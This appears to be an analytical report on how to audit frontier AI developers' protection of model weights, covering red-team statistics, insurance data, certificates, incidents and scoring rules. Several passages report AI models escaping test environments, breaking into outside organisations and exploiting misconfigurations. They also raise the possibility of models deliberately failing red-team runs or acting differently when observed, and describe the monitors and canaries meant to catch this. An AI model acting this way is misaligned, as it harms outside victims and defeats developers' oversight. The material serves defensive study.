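The attempts also have to be comparable. If a developer repairs a weakness after the third of ten attempts, the last seven test a different system from the first three. When a team succeeds and the developer fixes the flaw, a retest can show that this route no longer works, but the developer can't leave out the success and present only the earlier failed attempts as evidence of security.

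Hired attackers also differ from real ones. According to the Bank of England, real attackers may have months to prepare and aren't bound by the legal and ethical limits that make it hard for testers to learn about a bank's internal networks. The bank can also suspend a test to prevent damage, whereas a thief who has reached an AI developer's stored model weights doesn't have to stop when a training run is at risk.

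Some differences make the hired team stronger. CBEST gives the threat intelligence specialists information about the systems in scope, and the testers can still simulate a serious flaw that the specialists found early and the bank has since repaired. The formula accounts only for the uncertainty from having few attempts, not for any of these differences. The 26% bound therefore applies to attempts like the ten in the test, and the bound for a real attacker could be higher or lower.

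### OpenAI's tests of its own infrastructure

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company published several accounts of attack tests on its own systems. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses AI models to search its systems for possible attack paths, including excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems. Such a search could find the job scheduler's route to the weights.

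On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described large-scale red-teaming by the company's strongest models, which found weaknesses in the barriers isolating them from the internet, the underlying machines and one another. OpenAI strengthened its defences in connection with resuming frontier training. Publishing unfavourable findings makes the account more credible than a statement that the system passed.

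OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now runs these tests continuously. Teams of models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents that they should be isolated from. The tests cover the research environment, where OpenAI trains models without live internet access. The company also monitors its models because the Hugging Face incident showed that it should not rely on isolation alone.

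These tests check whether a model can escape. They are also somewhat relevant to theft, because an intruder who controls a machine inside the cluster has to get the weights past many of the same barriers. But they don't check whether a thief could break in, bribe an administrator, carry out a disk, or steal a released model from the serving fleet.

AI attackers can make far more attempts than a human team. If 1,000 independent runs all failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.3%. But runs of one model are far from independent. Gekker and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, so all 1,000 runs may miss the same weakness. A model that covertly worked against its developer could also fail on purpose. An auditor would need to know how many runs OpenAI made, which models it used, what access they started with and how often they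 succeeded. The auditor would also want human teams to attack the same barriers.

OpenAI has described other red-teaming that is easy to confuse with a test of its infrastructure. As part of its efforts to prevent misuse of its models, it has hired outside teams to try to bypass its "safety mitigations" from end to end. OpenAI says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also helped red-team the security of OpenAI's agent products. In either kind of exercise, testers could find serious problems without testing the checkpoint store.

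### How much weight attack tests deserve

The best argument for attack tests is that security depends on how controls work together. A red team that copies the dummy file through the job scheduler proves that this route is open, even if every control along it passed its audit. Nobody has to estimate whether the attack is feasible, and managers find the result hard to dismiss.

An auditor can test some defences without imitating a whole attack, for example by measuring the maximum speed of a hardware-limited connection or trying to open a test file from an unauthorised account. Some security specialists' view that only attack tests can show whether defences have any effect is therefore too strong. Gekker and colleagues also recommend mathematical proofs that a network node cannot send out more than a set amount of data. Such a proof covers every input, including those no red team would think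 of, but only if its assumptions about the hardware and software are true.

The main weakness of attack tests is coverage. A team that tries six of RAND's 38 attack vectors leaves 32 untested, and those may be the ones that the test's rules forbid or that take too long. Professional Security quotes a critic of CBEST who calls its tests "limited point in time assessments" and recommends combining them with automated testing of controls. The two methods complement each other because automated checks can cover thousands of accounts every night, and a red team can look for combinations of weaknesses that the automated rules don't cover.

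Because these tests have limited coverage, a successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. A single success by a team with an OC3 attacker's resources refutes the claim that such an attacker would fail, while a single failure barely supports it. The failure is stronger evidence if the team started with generous access and could choose its route.

Results also go out of date, sometimes without any change in the developer's systems. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI is changing the speed, scale and cost of both attack and defence, and that defenders may have only a temporary advantage. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI has also described the cyber capabilities of some openly released models as only a few months behind the frontier. OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling AI tools to defenders, but if that estimate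 is roughly right, criminals could soon have tools that only selected defenders can use today.

A CBEST project lasts longer than that gap, so its threat scenarios could be out of date before the bank has repaired the weaknesses. Testing every three years would be far too infrequent for a frontier developer. Gekker and colleagues suggest that continuous or nearly continuous attacks may be more useful than periodic ones. OpenAI's model-run tests are continuous, but outside human teams would still have to test attack routes through buildings, suppliers and staff.

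## What breaches, incidents and insurance data show

Unlike real thieves, red teams work within agreed limits. If controls and certificates work, attackers should succeed less often against organisations that have them than against similar organisations that don't. There is some evidence of this in ordinary industry, most of it from insurers, but almost none for frontier AI developers.

### Which controls go with fewer claims

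Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed studies that measured whether security measures work. They found no authority that collects this evidence and ranks controls by it. Attack surface management, which means finding and closing the systems an attacker could reach, consistently ranked as the most effective measure, and the speed of installing security updates came second. Woods and Seymour both work for Coalition, an insurer that also scans its customers' systems for exposed weaknesses, so the top result favours one of its services.

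One of the industry studies is Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, from 2023. Marsh McLennan sells insurance broking and security advice. It compared companies' answers to its security questionnaire with their American claims from November 2020 to November 2021, and calculated a ratio for each control:

ratio = *P*(claim | no control) / *P*(claim | control)

The ratio is the share of companies without the control that reported a claim, or an event that might have led to one, divided by the same share among companies with the control. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to report a claim or such an event.

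| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings and reapplies them | 5.58 | 96% |
| Software that manages administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| A target of seven days for fixing high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% |
| A target of seven days for fixing critical flaws | 1.57 | 53% |
| Multifactor login for all remote access | 1.25 | – |
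| Multifactor login for all administrator access | 0.85 | – |

The top result is encouraging for automated checks. A tool that reapplied the approved settings to the weight store every night would have removed the engineer's account within a day. But 96% of companies already had such software, so the ratio depends on the few that didn't. If there were 1,000 companies and 5% of those with the software reported a claim, a ratio of about 5.5 would mean 11 claims among the 40 companies without it. Four fewer claims among those 40 would lower the ratio to 3.5, and four more would raise it to 7.5.

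Taken literally, the ratio for administrator logins means that companies requiring multifactor login for administrators were about 18% more likely to report a claim. Marsh McLennan treats ratios below one as no discernible effect, but it treats ratios only slightly above one as evidence that a control helps. It also found a ratio of 1.44 for companies with multifactor login for remote access, administrators and their most sensitive data, and concluded that the control works only when a company uses it everywhere. That may be right, but another possible explanation is that large companies attract more attacks and are also more likely to protect their administrators' accounts.

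The two results on updates also suggest that the ratios reflect more than the controls themselves. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, yet a seven-day target for high-severity flaws had the higher ratio. Only a quarter of companies had that target, and they were probably better run in other ways too. Marsh McLennan considered each control in isolation, so its ratios can't separate the effect of a control from the effect of good management. The companies also answered the questions themselves, and a company seeking insurance has a reason to answer yes.

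Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) updated the analysis. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. A rehearsal does little to keep an attacker out, so at least part of that difference probably reflects other ways in which companies that rehearse differ from those that don't.

The update's data on how thoroughly companies apply a control are more useful. For endpoint detection and response, which is software that watches computers for signs of an attack, each additional 25% of staff computers covered was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If that pattern held from no coverage to full coverage, the total reduction would be about 34%. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that 91% of companies had this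 software by 2025, up from 82% in 2023. When nearly every company has it, an auditor who records only its presence learns almost nothing about how companies differ. Recording the share of computers it covers is more useful.

### Certificates and claims

The strongest published claim for a certificate concerns Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme covering five basic technical controls. Companies at the lower level assess themselves, and a certification body verifies their answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds an independent tester's check of a sample of their systems.

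According to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), published by Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT), certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, later gave a figure of 92%, which came from the company that provides the insurance included free with the certificate. A UK minister said in 2024 that the figure allowed the government to "prove" that the scheme improves security.

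An insurance comparison can't prove that by itself. Comparing organisations with the same policy is better than comparing certified companies with everyone else, because all of them have insurance. But organisations choose whether to seek a certificate. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports just over 31,000 certificates among more than five million eligible organisations, or about 0.6%. Such a small group may well have been unusually careful beforehand. Certified organisations in DSIT's survey thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. Some organisations that received their insurance free may also have forgotten they had it, and so claimed less often after an attack.

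DSIT found that the main reason organisations first sought the certificate, given by 35%, was that government contracts required it, which makes self-selection less worrying. Researchers could compare those organisations' claims before and after the requirement with claims from similar companies that never bid for such contracts. That would come closer to measuring the certificate's effect.

The minister also said that organisations that require their suppliers to hold the certificate have fewer incidents involving suppliers. Only 8% of certified organisations told DSIT they had noticed a drop in these incidents, while 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

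Even if the certificate accounted for the whole 92%, that would be little evidence about the theft of model weights. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* says the scheme is meant to stop attacks from the internet that use publicly known tools. This threat is closest to RAND's OC1 and OC2 attackers. Insurance claims also come mostly from attacks that the victim notices, such as ransomware. If a spy secretly copies a company's weights, the company still has its own copy and may never discover the theft or file a claim.

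Evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 is much thinner. A student thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024, and identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to prevention. But data on breached organisations alone can't show whether certified companies are breached less often, because that also depends on how many similar companies are certified. If ten of the 40 victims held certificates, certified companies would have the lower breach rate only if they made up more than a quarter of all similar companies.

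*The stock market impact of information security* (2019) examines whether share prices react when companies gain an ISO/IEC 27001 or Cyber Essentials certificate. A rise would show that investors value certificates, possibly because certificates win contracts.

In DSIT's survey, 42% of the 53 organisations with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 55%. Even at 28%, many ISO/IEC 27001-certified organisations would lack some basic protections. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may cover only part of an organisation, which could explain some of this result.

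### Hospitals and outside-in ratings

American hospitals must follow security rules under HIPAA, a federal law on health data, and report large breaches. Few organisations comply fully, which makes it hard to compare breaches at compliant and non-compliant ones. *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* cites federal audits from 2016 and 2017 in which 86% of organisations had not done a thorough risk analysis and 94% fell short on risk management.

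*Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* draws on 205 yearly records from hospitals that suffered a breach and 2,405 from hospitals that never did. The breached group spent an average of $32.4 million on health IT capital, against $10.8 million in the other group. This difference does not show that IT spending causes breaches, because the breached hospitals were larger and 61% were teaching hospitals, compared with 7% of the others. Adjusting for size alone would not remove the difference, since the breached hospitals also spent more per dollar of value added, about 7.6 cents against 5.7 cents.

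Better security can raise the number of breaches a hospital reports, because the hospital detects more of them. A hospital that notices 30% of 20 intrusions reports six, while one that notices 80% of 10 reports eight and looks worse despite having had half as many intrusions.

Security rating companies scan an organisation from the internet for problems such as missing updates and exposed services, so their ratings don't rely on what the organisation says about itself. Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* compared thousands of organisations that had incidents with others that had none, and found that 14 measures from Bitsight, which sells such ratings, correlated with incidents. The correlation was statistically significant, but in a sample of thousands even a weak relationship can be. A bad rating would be a useful warning about an AI developer's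 public-facing systems, but a good rating wouldn't show who can read its stored model weights, because a scanner outside the company can't check those permissions.

### Target's breach after a passed assessment

In September 2013, an assessor certified that the American retailer Target met PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. Two months later, attackers entered its network and went on to steal about 40 million card numbers. The staff of the US Senate's Commerce Committee reconstructed the attack the following year in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach*.

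The attackers got in using login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network. They then moved to the payment systems and installed malware on the tills. Detection software raised several alarms, but Target's staff did not act on them. Target confirmed the breach only after the Justice Department contacted it in December.

The clearest failure was the response to those alarms. Target had the control and the software worked, but staff overlooked an alarm in November. An assessor in September could not have seen that happen, but could have triggered a harmless alarm to see whether anyone responded.

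The attackers also found a route between systems that should have been separate. Under PCI DSS, a company can leave systems out of the assessment if it isolates them from those that handle cards. The committee's staff concluded that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems properly. Because the scope of an assessment depends on this isolation, the isolation is itself a security control that needs testing. The same is true when an AI developer excludes its research network from an audit because the network "cannot reach" the weights.

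PCI DSS had no control covering the last step of the attack, in which malware read card numbers from the tills' memory, where they were briefly unencrypted. The standard required companies to encrypt the numbers only in storage and when sending them over public networks. Confidential computing addresses the same weakness for model weights.

Defenders of PCI DSS have often responded to such cases by saying that the victim could not really have been compliant at the time. Investigators nearly always find some lapse at a breached company, so this argument could excuse the standard after almost any breach. They would probably find lapses at many companies that have not been breached, too. If the defenders are right, a passed assessment is also poor evidence of compliance two months later.

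### Ordinary security incidents at AI developers and their suppliers

Most of the better-documented incidents at AI developers in 2025 and 2026, apart from those their own models caused, were of kinds familiar to any security team. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database containing chat histories and secret keys open to the internet without a password. That spring, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published a key on the code-sharing site GitHub. For about two months, anyone who found it could have queried private xAI models. In August, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before he left.

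Suppliers were another weak point. In November 2025, OpenAI said that an attacker had taken names, email addresses and other details of some of its API customers from Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting software to AI models. The data supplier Mercor was among the companies affected. TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve.

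Two incidents at Anthropic involved no break-in. In February 2026, the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. In March, it accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in a routine release.

The table lists the closest SP 800-53 control for each incident and an estimate of whether an ordinary audit, using interviews and samples, would have found the weakness beforehand. Investigators with internal records might classify some incidents differently.

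| Incident | Closest control | Would an ordinary audit have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open database | Access enforcement (AC-3) | Yes, if the database was in scope |
| xAI's published key | Management of passwords and keys (IA-5) | Unlikely without a search of public code |
| Files allegedly copied at xAI | Least privilege (AC-6), staff departures (PS-4) | It could find excessive access, but not the employee's intentions |
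| OpenAI customer data at Mixpanel | External services (SA-9) | Only through an audit of Mixpanel |
| Mass collection of Claude's answers | No specific control | No, because each request could pass for normal use |
| Malicious code in LiteLLM | Software integrity (SI-7), supply chain (SR-3) | Unlikely, because the code arrived in a new version |
| Publication of Claude Code's source | Review of public content (AC-22) | Only by testing the release process |

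The catalogue had a relevant control for six of the seven incidents. The exception was the mass collection of Claude's answers, which corresponds to model distillation on RAND's list of attacks. But an ordinary audit would probably have found only one of the weaknesses, so developers seem to need closer testing of controls more than longer lists of them. None of the companies reported the theft of a frontier model's weights in these incidents.

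### When the attacker is the developer's own model

The incidents that attracted most attention in 2026 came from the developers' own models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had left test environments and reached real organisations' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July by exploiting an unknown flaw. In other cases someone had misconfigured the test, so a supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet. The general catalogues cover network isolation, and an auditor could have found the misconfigurations by trying to open an outside website from inside the test. But those catalogues were written with little thought that an organisation's own software might look for a way out.

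SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three in which models had reached real systems. Random sampling would have been a poor way to find them, since a sample of 300 runs would have had about a 0.6% chance of including even one. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

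Irregular, the security company behind the research agenda on audit protocols, had supplied some of the test environments. It later traced the problems that its customers had publicly disclosed to one fault in one scenario. A supplier that serves several developers can pass the same fault to all of them, even if each developer's own controls are sound. SC Media's commentator recommends that evaluators record the exact configuration of every run, so that a customer can later ask whether a newly discovered fault affected its tests.

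### The practices of October 2026

Three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, responded on 16 October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The NSA is the signals intelligence agency, and CISA is responsible for civilian cyber security. The document contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

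It introduces the term "SI control incident", using the government's new name for AI, for an event in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and thereby compromises limits set by its operator. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

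Developers should also protect model weights by limiting agents' access to what their tasks need, restricting agents' network connections to an approved list where possible, and paying particular attention to routes for copying weights or running a model unmonitored. They should expect agents to find misconfigurations often, and so should assume an agent will use a forgotten account or a job scheduler with too many permissions.

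According to an article in the National Law Review, developers should keep agents away from the logs that record their actions and place "canaries", which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. After an incident, developers should confirm that the repaired controls would have caught it, for example by replaying what the agent did. An auditor could watch this retest or ask for the record of it.

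The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want developers to work with independent external auditors and evaluators before anything goes wrong, to assess how developers control and monitor agents and detect incidents. Senior leaders should allow a training run to start or resume only if they are satisfied with the risk. These recommendations cover agents' permissions but not theft by people.

Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily for this work on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established cybersecurity firms. The critics have a point about testing whether a network is isolated, which cybersecurity firms do every day. But those firms have much less experience of judging whether a model is behaving differently because it has detected that it is being observed. An audit of agent controls needs both skills, and a developer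 could hire a separate firm for each.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the document for leaving out actions that an attacker causes by feeding an agent malicious instructions. It also objects that the document lists the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network as layers to monitor, but omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. Its author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, has a commercial interest in the subject, but his second objection is still serious for weight stores because the simplest way for an agent to read a checkpoint is through a permitted account. The practice on least privilege covers part of this gap by limiting what those accounts can do.

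Much of the wording would also be hard to audit, because two auditors could disagree about whether an action was "significant" or whether a single-use machine was "possible". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, because methods designed for conventional software may be incomplete for AI.

### Too few developers, and too few reports

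Insurers can compare thousands of companies, but only a handful of developers train frontier models. Suppose there were six, three with a demanding security certificate and three without. Even if thieves robbed all three uncertified developers and none of the others, that exact split would have a one in 20 chance of happening by luck if the certificate made no difference. Real developers can't be divided this way, because nearly all the leading American ones advertise SOC 2 reports for at least some products. Developers that adopt stricter controls may also face the most capable attackers.

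The absence of known thefts is weak evidence too. Suppose six developers each went two years without a known theft of weights. If we treat these as 12 independent developer-years, the formula for failed attacks gives a 95% upper bound of about 22% on the yearly chance that a developer has a theft that becomes known. If only half of all thefts become known, the bound on the yearly chance of any theft is about 44%.

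Nobody knows the true share, and a developer that discovers a theft may prefer to keep it quiet. The law doesn't always require disclosure. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* cites Mackenzie Arnold's view that even the Hugging Face breach seemingly would not be reportable under the California, New York and Illinois laws. California's developers send the state regular reports on the risks of using their models internally, but these aren't public.

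The number of disclosed incidents is uncertain. A TechRadar writer found roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents at four developers between July and October 2026, but the number was probably over 80 by his tally of company reports and documented instances. Some victims were not told for months. For example, he writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach.

The October practices could improve the record if developers followed them. The agencies ask for voluntary reports of near-misses as well as incidents, and near-misses should be more common than thefts. With enough reports, researchers could check whether developers with particular controls have fewer near-misses, which no one can do with thefts of weights. Insurers may collect similar data, since the new definitions will probably appear in their questionnaires, according to the article in the National Law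 Review. As with hospitals, however, the reporting would be biased, because a developer that looks harder for near-misses would at first appear to have more of them.

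## From control findings to a score, and from a score to assurance

There are almost no known thefts of model weights to learn from, so anyone who turns control findings into a compliance score has to judge how much each finding should count. Two developers can get the same score even though one's weights are much easier to steal.

### Four scoring rules

The simplest score is the share of applicable controls that a developer passes:

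*S* = controls passed / controls that apply

If the score is the percentage of applicable controls passed, a developer that passes 90 of 100 scores 90%. If it persuades the assessor that five of its ten failed controls don't apply to its systems, it scores 90 out of 95, or almost 95%, without improving anything. This method also counts a missing training record and an unprotected weight store as equal failures.

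A weighted sum deducts more for serious failures. The US Defense Department uses one for contractors that have to follow SP 800-171, a NIST list of 110 security requirements. Under the method published by DoD (2020), a contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it doesn't meet:

*S* = 110 − sum of the points for unmet requirements

The assessor deducts five points for a failure that could lead to significant exploitation of the network or the theft of protected data, three if the effect is specific and confined, and one if it is limited or indirect. The deduction is up to five points for 44 requirements, three for 14 and one for 51. The remaining requirement is a written security plan, and the assessor can't produce a score without it. A contractor that had a plan but met no other requirement would lose 313 points and score −203, the bottom of the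 range given in SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-171 Assessment*.

A contractor that meets 88 of the 110 requirements could score anywhere from 0 to 88, depending on which 22 it fails. This weighting separates serious failures from minor ones, but it suits military documents better than model weights. A contractor loses five points for poor control of removable media, but only one for failing to divide duties so that no one person can do damage alone, and one for failing to control where protected information flows. Those two one-point requirements would be among the most important for an AI developer worried about an employee copying its weights.

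An organisation can also get a perfect score despite known gaps. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, part of the US rules for certifying defence contractors, counts a requirement as met if the contractor has a suitable plan for a temporary deficiency and is making progress on it. It does the same for permanent exceptions described in the security plan. Under these rules, an AI developer could keep full marks for access control while an engineer still had an extra account that could read the model weights.

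DoD assigns low confidence to a score from a self-assessment, medium confidence to one from a review of the security plan by department staff, and high confidence to one from a thorough check of the evidence. Even the thorough check doesn't require the assessor to have access to the contractor's network, so a high-confidence score may rest on weaker evidence than an audit that queries the weight store directly would provide.

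A maturity grade records how well established a control is. For example, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) grades incident response 0 for no plan, 1 for a draft, 2 for trained staff and 3 for regular drills that lead to improvements. The grades are in order, but the steps between them aren't necessarily equal, which makes averages hard to interpret. A company with grades of 0 and 3 on two controls has the same average as one with 1 and 2, although only the first company lacks a control completely.

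The strictest rule takes the lowest grade among all the controls:

*S* = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

The first level of the defence contractors' scheme uses a minimum rule, so one unmet requirement fails the whole assessment. At the third level, a contractor needs a perfect second-level score before it can start, and then earns one point for each additional requirement it meets. A minimum rule is useful when any single gap would be fatal, but it can't show progress. A developer that repaired 39 of 40 weak controls could see no change in its score.

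### An AI framework with executable rules

Huang and colleagues wanted AI security assessments that others could repeat. Their framework turns evidence about an AI project into ratings of how feasible various attacks are, using rules that a program can run.

An assessor starts with files the project already produces, such as settings, build logs and vulnerability scans. A rubric defines 62 controls and sets four possible grades for each. For the encryption of weights, 0 means none, 1 means ad hoc encryption, 2 means encryption in storage only, and 3 means end-to-end encryption with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that protects the keys.

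The rules are based on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems and the mitigations for them. The researchers chose which controls provide each mitigation. Some are mandatory, while others can compensate for one another. The strength of a mitigation is

*μ* = min(lowest mandatory grade, highest compensating grade)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that restricting access to stored weights requires access control (grade 3) and encryption (grade 2), and that either an audit trail (grade 1) or an inventory (grade 3) can provide the compensating part. The strength is then 2, the lower of 2 and 3.

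Each attack technique has core mitigations, which block the attack directly, and optional ones, which add further protection. The program works down this table and stops at the first row that applies:

| Feasibility of the attack | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | Any core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | Any core mitigation has strength 1, or any optional one has strength 0 |
| 1 | Any core mitigation has strength 2, or any optional one has strength 1 |
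| 0 (lowest) | None of the above |

If access control on stored weights is a core mitigation with strength 2, the attack has a feasibility of at least 1. If the assessor finds the engineer's account and lowers the access control grade to 1, feasibility rises to at least 2.

The system's owner also rates the impact of each attack from 0 to 3. The program multiplies each attack's feasibility by its impact and adds up the results. Huang and colleagues gave all 54 techniques an impact of 2 in their tests, so the worst possible total was 54 × 3 × 2 = 324. They describe the total as a rough summary and not a calibrated measure of risk.

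### What the formal verification proves

With the 15 controls used in the tests, there are more than a billion possible combinations of grades. Huang and colleagues used an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical conditions, to look for any combination that would make the rules misbehave. They checked four properties:

| Property | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Boundedness | Every result stays between 0 and 3 |
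| Totality | Every combination of grades produces a result |
| Ordered consistency | The program applies the rules in the declared order |
| Monotonicity | Improving a control never makes an attack look more feasible |

The solver ran 302 searches and found no counterexample. This check is an advantage over an ordinary scoring spreadsheet, where a misplaced sign could penalise a developer for improving its security.

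However, the proof doesn't show that the grades are true, that the mitigations stop the attacks, or that the researchers chose the right core mitigations. A set of rules that rated every attack as infeasible, whatever the evidence, would also have all four properties.

One item in the full rubric shows how such an error could happen. It grades openness to untrusted input from 0 (closed) to 3 (fully open), so, unlike on the other items, a higher grade means more exposure. The paper marks this item with a dagger, but the tests didn't include it. If a programmer forgot to reverse the scale, the program could still pass the monotonicity check while scoring more exposure as better security.

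### Testing the framework on five projects

The researchers applied the framework to fixed versions of five open-source AI projects. They then calculated what would happen if each project had top grades on the same eight controls, leaving out one that didn't apply to Ultralytics. The controls included vulnerability scanning, a list of software components and incident response.

| Project | Total before | Total after | Attacks rated 3 before | Attacks rated 3 after |
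|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Cassava Example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

All five totals improved, but every project still had attacks with the highest feasibility. KServe's total fell by 7% even though its 19 most feasible attacks stayed as feasible as before. An attacker who planned to use one of those 19 would have found the project no harder to attack. Huang and colleagues report the worst case separately from the total, so readers can see this.

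They also made two real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding automated code scanning and a list of software components. In each project, only one attack moved down a level, from 1 to 0.

The results depend heavily on how the rules combine controls. When the researchers made every control mandatory, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements. The rule was too strict to distinguish a project with several good controls from one with none.

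The grades also depend on the assessor. Two people graded 15 controls on two projects and gave the same grade in 18 of 30 cases. They differed by more than one level in only one case, and the paper concludes that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. That may be too optimistic, because in seven of the 12 disagreements one assessor gave a 0 and the other a higher grade. If a control is mandatory for a core mitigation, a 0 gives the attack the highest feasibility. The paper doesn't report how the totals would change with the second assessor's grades.

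The tests have little direct relevance to the theft of a frontier model. The researchers used public code repositories and counted a control as missing if they found no evidence of it. They left out 47 of the 62 controls, including weight encryption. For access control, an assessor could rely on a project's documentation, which shows what the software can do but not how a company has configured it. A developer could apply the same rules to private evidence about its weight store, but people who know that system would need to check the choice of controls and core mitigations.

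### Giving points for stopping attacks

FedRAMP's threat-based method chooses points by looking at known attacks. In its 2022 version, specialists judged how well SP 800-53 controls protect against, detect and respond to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. They rated each effect as limited, moderate or significant. If *P*, *D* and *R* are the numerical values of those ratings, the value of one part of a control is

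*V* = sum over attacks of *h* × (0.4*P* + 0.3*D* + 0.3*R*)

Here *h* is the attack's value on a threat heat map from CISA. For the same rating, preventing an attack scores a third more than detecting it.

This is more informative than counting controls, because a control that works against many important attacks is worth more points. But documentation can also account for a substantial share of the points. In FedRAMP's example, AC-2, the control on managing accounts, the practical parts are worth 63.25 points. The definitions and records are worth 20.63, about a quarter of the total.

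The points also depend on old and partly indirect judgements. FedRAMP's first exercise covered just over 200 techniques and took almost a year. The next covered 686 pairs of attacker goals and techniques, so the team relied on an existing mapping between controls and attacks. Where the mapping had gaps, some controls inherited scores from related ones. New attacks require another round of scoring, and methods designed for ordinary computer systems may undervalue controls that matter mainly for model weights.

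FedRAMP's method then combines the results into maturity levels for broader capabilities. In one example, a system has implemented 73% of account management, 80% of separation of duties and 100% of least privilege. Its maturity level is 84%, which equals the simple average of the three, so the 100% for least privilege partly hides the gaps in account management.

FedRAMP also suggests that organisations could save time by assessing only controls above a chosen value. This would be risky for a weight store, because a control with few points overall might be the only one blocking a particular route to the weights.

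### Grading developers from public documents

Outsiders who can't inspect a developer's systems can still grade what it publishes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected public evidence and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew.

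The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas. In the July edition, Anthropic had the highest score, 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3, which earned a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A small difference in score can change the letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 was 0.02 below the value for a C+.

These grades provide almost no evidence of how well companies protect their model weights from theft. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in this protection because they rarely disclose it. The experts do see what companies promise. For the previous edition, the institute recorded that Anthropic had named which attackers its security standard covered. Google DeepMind referred to RAND's SL2, SL3 and SL4 but didn't specify the measures because it expected them to change. If a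 company names the attackers, an auditor can test its controls against them, but an expert who only reads the document can't tell whether those controls work.

Some indicators have even less to do with security. Information sharing makes up a sixth of the overall grade, and its ten indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. A company could therefore improve its grade without changing who can read its weights.

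The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure more directly. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average company's score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. But the researchers also added indicators and companies, so the drop may partly reflect a harder test and a different group. A developer's security score can likewise fall when an auditor adds controls to the list.

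### Two developers with 95 points

Suppose developers A and B each pass 95 of 100 equally weighted controls. A fails five paperwork controls: it hasn't reviewed its security policy this year, some training records are missing, one contact list is out of date, two supplier questionnaires are unsigned, and nobody filed the minutes of a security meeting.

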